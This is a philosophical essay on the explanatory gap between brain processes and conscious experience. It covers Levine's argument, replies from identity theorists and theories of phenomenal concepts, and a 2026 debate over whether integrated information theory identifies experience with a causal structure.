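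Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it as whatever makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise, and causes sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules can do these things. Levine says that once we understand this explanation, there is nothing more about heat to understand. How warmth feels is a separate question that belongs to the problem about experience.

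Neuroscientists could explain part of what we know about pain in the same way, by tracing how a sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite other fibres, which make the person pull away. But we also know pain by how it feels, and nothing about the fibres' firing seems to fit this feeling better than any other. Levine makes the same point about colour. Suppose we have a full physical account of what happens in people who look at a ripe red apple, and another for people who look at a cucumber. It seems just as easy to imagine the experience of red accompanying the second account as the first.

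Functionalists face the same question. If being in pain is being in a state with certain causes and effects, we can still ask why such a state should feel the way pain does. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China organized to carry out the functions that define pain. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain.

One could answer that some facts have no explanation. Levine accepts this for the gravitational constant, which belongs to the basic laws of physics and isn't derived from anything deeper. But consciousness seems to occur only in highly organized systems. He finds it odd that unexplained facts should turn up at that level, when materialists expect to explain everything else there by what happens at lower levels.

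Levine thinks the gap also prevents us from finding out which physical property pain is, even if it is one. Suppose that pain in human beings always goes with C-fibre firing, and that we meet aliens who behave as we do when hurt but have hydraulic nervous systems, in which "D-valves" open. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or it might be the wider property of having either firing C-fibres or opening D-valves. Both hypotheses fit everything we know about human beings. We could decide between them if we understood what makes C-fibre firing hurt, because we could then check whether the opening of D-valves has that feature too.

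### Do identities need explaining?

Many identity theorists reply that Levine is asking for an explanation that no identity has. Papineau (2010) writes in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, "Identities need no explanation." Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can sensibly ask why he used two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, because nothing makes a person himself, and he could not have been anyone else. Block and Stalnaker (1999) take the same view in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, agrees that even if experiences are neural events, we can't explain that identity, just as it is futile to ask why water is H2O.

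If so, we need to know why the question seems so pressing about pain and not about water. Papineau answers that we don't fully believe the identity. Even people who call themselves materialists say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. But H2O doesn't give rise to water the way fire gives rise to smoke, because H2O is water. Materialists also find it easy to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experiences. Yet anyone who knows that Cicero was Tully finds it absurd to suppose that Cicero might have existed without Tully. So Papineau thinks that we are all dualists at heart. If we think of pain as something extra that B produces, we will want to know how B produces it, and why B produces pain rather than an itch.

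Papineau denies that this tendency is evidence for dualism. If physics is complete, non-physical feelings have no physical effects, so they can't cause people to say there is a gap. People would say so whether or not dualism were true. He expects the feeling of a gap to persist even in people who accept the arguments for materialism, just as we feel that the ground is still although we know that the earth moves.

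Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reply that an identity might need no explanation in one sense but need one in another. Nothing makes water H2O, but we can work out that water is H2O from other facts. To do so, someone would need to know all the physical facts, including how H2O behaves and where it is. They would also need to know how things look and feel to people, because we partly identify water in that way. They would need to know that nothing else exists, such as a nonphysical substance that plays the same role as H2O. Finally, they would need to know which location is their own, in case another planet has a different liquid in its rivers. Chalmers and Jackson argue that anyone who knew all this and had the concept of water could conclude that water is H2O without further observation.

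This doesn't require a definition of "water". People can tell whether someone in a story knows a fact or has only made a lucky guess, though philosophers have looked for a definition of knowledge for decades without agreeing on one. Names are no exception. If someone accepts that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that our use of the name goes back to him, but insists that Twain never existed, there is no further fact for them to discover.

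Most identity theorists concede that we can't work out in this way that B is a toothache. They have to add the identity as a separate premise, which Chalmers and Jackson call "epistemically primitive", meaning that it doesn't follow from more basic truths. It then has the same place in their explanations as a basic law has in a dualist's:

| View | Can we work out from the physical facts that Ruth is in pain? | What else do we need? |
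|---|---|---|
| Pain is definable by its causes and effects | Yes | Nothing |
| Dualism | No | A basic law that joins B to toothache |
| Identity theory without such a definition | No | The identity of B with toothache |

Papineau doubts that even "water is H2O" passes this test, because he doubts that "water" has enough descriptive meaning. He also asks what we would gain if an identity did pass. We can accept that pain is B on ordinary evidence, without working it out by reasoning alone. We can then explain why injury leads to pain and why pain makes people pull away, because injury causes B and B makes people pull away.

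Papineau is right that it makes no sense to ask what makes a thing itself, but this doesn't answer Levine's question about the aliens. A materialist with no dualist leanings can still wonder whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or the wider property that includes the opening of D-valves. Chalmers and Jackson are also right that the identity theory loses some of the advantage Smart claimed for it, since we have to accept its identities, like the dualist's laws, without deriving them. They also argue that, among objective truths about nature, only basic laws can be epistemically primitive, so the supposed identities must really be laws. An identity theorist can deny this if there is a good reason why an identity involving pain, unlike other identities, can't be derived.

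### Phenomenal concepts

The usual reason is that we think about our experiences in a special way. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. A dualist concludes that there are facts beyond the physical ones. An identity theorist can say that Mary already knew about the experience as a brain process and has now gained a second way of thinking about it.

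This second way of thinking is a phenomenal concept. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes several theories of how such concepts work:

| Theory | Defenders | Comparison | Why we can't work out the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Brian Loar | Recognising a cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany | We recognise the feeling directly, and not by a description that B could fit |
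| Separate roles | Christopher Hill | Two faculties with their own methods of reasoning | No reasoning leads from one faculty's concepts to the other's |
| Pointing | John Perry and others | "Now", which we can't apply from a complete history of the world alone | No objective description tells us that it is about *this* state |
| Quotation | Papineau and Block | A word inside quotation marks | The thought about an experience contains the experience, or a copy of it |

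If any of these theories is right, the gap is between two ways of thinking, and we should expect it even if both are about the same thing.

The last theory also offers an explanation of why the identity seems false. When Ruth thinks "This ache is B", the first half of her thought may include an ache, real or imagined. The second half includes no ache, so she may feel that it leaves out the pain. But a thought can be about pain without containing any, just as a description of a fire needn't be hot. Papineau calls this mistake the antipathetic fallacy.

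Pär Sundström objects that this explanation predicts too much. Only the first half of "The experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience" is likely to call up an experience of red, so the sentence should seem false too, but nobody finds it hard to believe. Papineau suggests that we may also imagine red when we think about John's experience, and admits that this needs more research. Andrew Melnyk proposes instead that we normally accept an identity by merging two mental files, and that we can't merge the files for pain and for B because they depend on different parts of the brain.

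Chalmers argues that no theory of this sort can do what materialists want. Let C be whatever special feature the theory attributes to our concepts. The argument is then:

1. Either we can conceive of a creature physically just like us that lacks C, or we can't.
2. If we can, there is an explanatory gap between the physical facts and C, so the theory has only moved the gap.
3. If we can't, then zombies, as we conceive of them, have C.
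4. But zombies don't know what we know about experience.
5. So if zombies have C, C doesn't explain our knowledge of experience.
6. Either way, C can't both have a physical explanation and explain our situation.

In support of the fourth step, Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving her room. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things together, and perhaps the knowledge that she is in "this" state. But she has no experience of red, so she learns nothing about what it is like. Katalin Balog replies that when a zombie says "I am conscious", "conscious" refers to a brain state the zombie is in, so the zombie speaks truly. Chalmers finds this implausible. He thinks that if one zombie insisted that they were both conscious in a sense that goes beyond their functions, and another denied it, the second would be right.

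The argument shows that a physical account of C wouldn't, by itself, convince anyone that Mary's new knowledge is knowledge of a brain process. But it could explain why people would report a gap. Zombie Mary would say, just as Mary does, that she could never have worked this out in her room. If C accounts for that remark in physical terms, we can explain the reports whether or not the identity is true. An identity theorist can add that a physical duplicate of Mary would have her experience and knowledge, because the experience is physical. That reply assumes the identity, which is fair when answering an objection, but it doesn't support the identity. So phenomenal concepts can make the gap less damaging, but they don't help us choose between C-fibres and D-valves.

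### Which side does the explaining?

Identity is symmetric, but explanation and reduction are not. Chemists explain why water expands on freezing by describing H2O molecules, but nobody explains the molecules by describing water as the stuff in rivers.

If water is H2O, neither is more basic than the other. If H2O were more basic than water, then by Leibniz's law it would be more basic than itself. But the description "H2O", unlike "water", describes how the parts are arranged, and we can use that arrangement to explain other things. People can therefore accept an identity and still disagree about which description is more informative.

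Feigl did this in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*. On his view, we have double knowledge of certain events in the brain. Ruth knows her toothache by acquaintance, because she has it, while a neuroscientist knows the same event by description, through instruments and theories. Following Moritz Schlick and Bertrand Russell, Feigl held that physical descriptions give us the structure of events and their place among causes and effects, but don't acquaint us with their qualities. Similarly, a map can show how a town's streets connect without showing what they are paved with.

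So Feigl can agree with Smart that the toothache is a brain process without agreeing that the physical description reveals its whole nature. The description refers to the whole event, including the hurting, but only Ruth is acquainted with the hurting. This gives a simple reason why neuroscientists can't work out how N feels from its structure. But if physical descriptions never reveal the qualities of events, we also can't tell from them whether the brain processes that nobody feels have qualities, or what those qualities would be like.

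### An experience as a structure

Integrated information theory, one of the two theories in the Cogitate test, also makes an identity claim. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, and his colleagues identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects, rather than with the brain or its activity. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) distinguishes this "strong" form of the theory from a "weak" form, whose supporters look only for measurable correlates of integrated information.

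In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) arrive at the structure by starting with properties that they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have matching properties, where "physical" means only that something can affect other things and be affected by them. This picks out a set of units, such as neurons, in their current state. Each group of units within the set may specify a cause and an effect that its members don't specify separately, which Grasso and colleagues call a distinction. Where the causes and effects of different distinctions overlap, there is a relation. The distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure, and the number Φ ("phi") measures how much consciousness there is.

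According to *We need to explain subjective experience* (Signorelli, Cea and Prentner, 2026), these causes and effects are more like the system's "best bet" about its past and future states, and the actual states may differ. So a list of which neurons fired, and when, does not describe the Φ-structure.

Grasso and colleagues apply the method to the way a page looks spread out in space. They think this experience consists of "spots", or regions, that contain one another, overlap and join into larger ones. Each spot is simply "here", so they say that it points to itself. In a row of units where neighbours affect each other in both directions, a group of three, C, D and E, also points to itself, because it has its cause and its effect over those same three units. In a row where the influence runs one way, the same group has its cause over D and E and its effect over C and D, so it points away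 from itself. Grasso and colleagues match this with the feeling of one moment giving way to the next.

This is close to the objective description of experience that Nagel hoped for, because someone who had never seen anything could follow it. Experiments might also distinguish it from Place's theory. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing the causal structure of the relevant neurons would change the experience even if their activity stayed much the same. Someone who identifies the experience with the activity has no reason to expect that.

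The theory also uses "an experience" for something much shorter than a toothache. Grasso and colleagues use the phrase for the briefest moment of experience, and warn against confusing this with a process that takes place in clock time, citing a 2025 paper by Tononi and Melanie Boly. Ruth's ten minutes of throbbing would be a series of experiences, each identical to its own structure. Even then, the theory explains little about her ache. Pain, unlike space, is hard to break down by introspection, and Grasso and colleagues describe their approach to such qualities as a proof of concept.

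Even for space, matching an experience to a Φ-structure is not enough to show that they are identical. Each part of the experience may correspond to one part of the structure, but each note in a performance may also correspond to one mark in a score, and the performance is not the score. As with correlations, the match is evidence, but the theorists need a further argument for identity.

### The 2026 exchange

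Signorelli and colleagues object that the theory's explanations run in the wrong direction. Their argument is roughly this:

1. According to integrated information theory, experience is what exists most fundamentally, and physical existence is something that conscious observers infer.
2. The theory explains experience by a Φ-structure, which is a physical notion in this sense.
3. In successful scientific identities, such as water and H2O, the side that does the explaining also reveals the more fundamental nature of the thing.
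4. So the theory explains what is more fundamental by what is less fundamental, contrary to the best-known identities in science.

Critics compare the theory to an impossible triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks fine but the whole could not exist. They also object that experience itself explains nothing. In one example from the theory's supporters, two networks keep an eye fixed on a target equally well, but only one has the grid-like structure that is supposed to go with visual experience. Each network's ordinary workings fully explain what it does, so the experience seems to play no part in it.

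Signorelli and colleagues suggest that supporters could reverse the explanation and show how the structure of spatial experience requires a grid of neurons. Or they could treat neither side as more fundamental and let descriptions of experience and of the brain constrain each other. Such an explanation would be like explaining football by its rules, which define the game without describing a mechanism that produces it.

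In a November reply, *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, Hendren (2026) accepts that the theory breaks with the usual pattern. Other scientific identities explain one thing that we observe from outside in terms of another. Here we are trying to explain subjectivity, which each of us knows to exist before we infer anything about the world. So Hendren thinks we should change our standards for explanation. The Φ-structure offers "a new view on" experience from the third person, rather than revealing its "true nature".

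Hendren also rejects the idea that the Φ-structure is secondary, and calls it "equally primary". In Hendren's view, the substrate is secondary, such as the neurons as an outside observer finds them. Hendren cites Tononi and Boly for this, and for the view that consciousness is a matter of being rather than doing. Hendren says the criticism would be valid if the theory claimed that experience arises from neurons or is one of their functions. Hendren agrees with the critics that the theory's supporters could learn from methods that compare many people's descriptions of their experiences.

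Hendren is right to call the two sides equally primary, since if an experience is a Φ-structure, neither can be more fundamental than the other. For the same reason, Signorelli and colleagues can't strictly say that H2O is more fundamental than water. Their objection works better as a question about descriptions, which Hendren answers much as Feigl does. On their view, we know one thing in two ways, from within by having it and from outside by its structure, and only the first gives us its nature.

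This answer limits what the Φ-structure can explain. Grasso and colleagues, including Hendren, say that the Φ-structure should account for everything in an experience "with no additional ingredients". But if it doesn't reveal the nature of the experience, it can at most account for how the parts of the experience are related. Levine could then ask why a structure of that shape feels like a toothache and not like an itch. Hendren hopes that by understanding the neural circuits for pain, we will eventually learn things about pain that we can't learn through introspection. Ruth might learn this way that her ache has parts she had never noticed, but she would have to compare the neural description with her ache to know that it described the ache.
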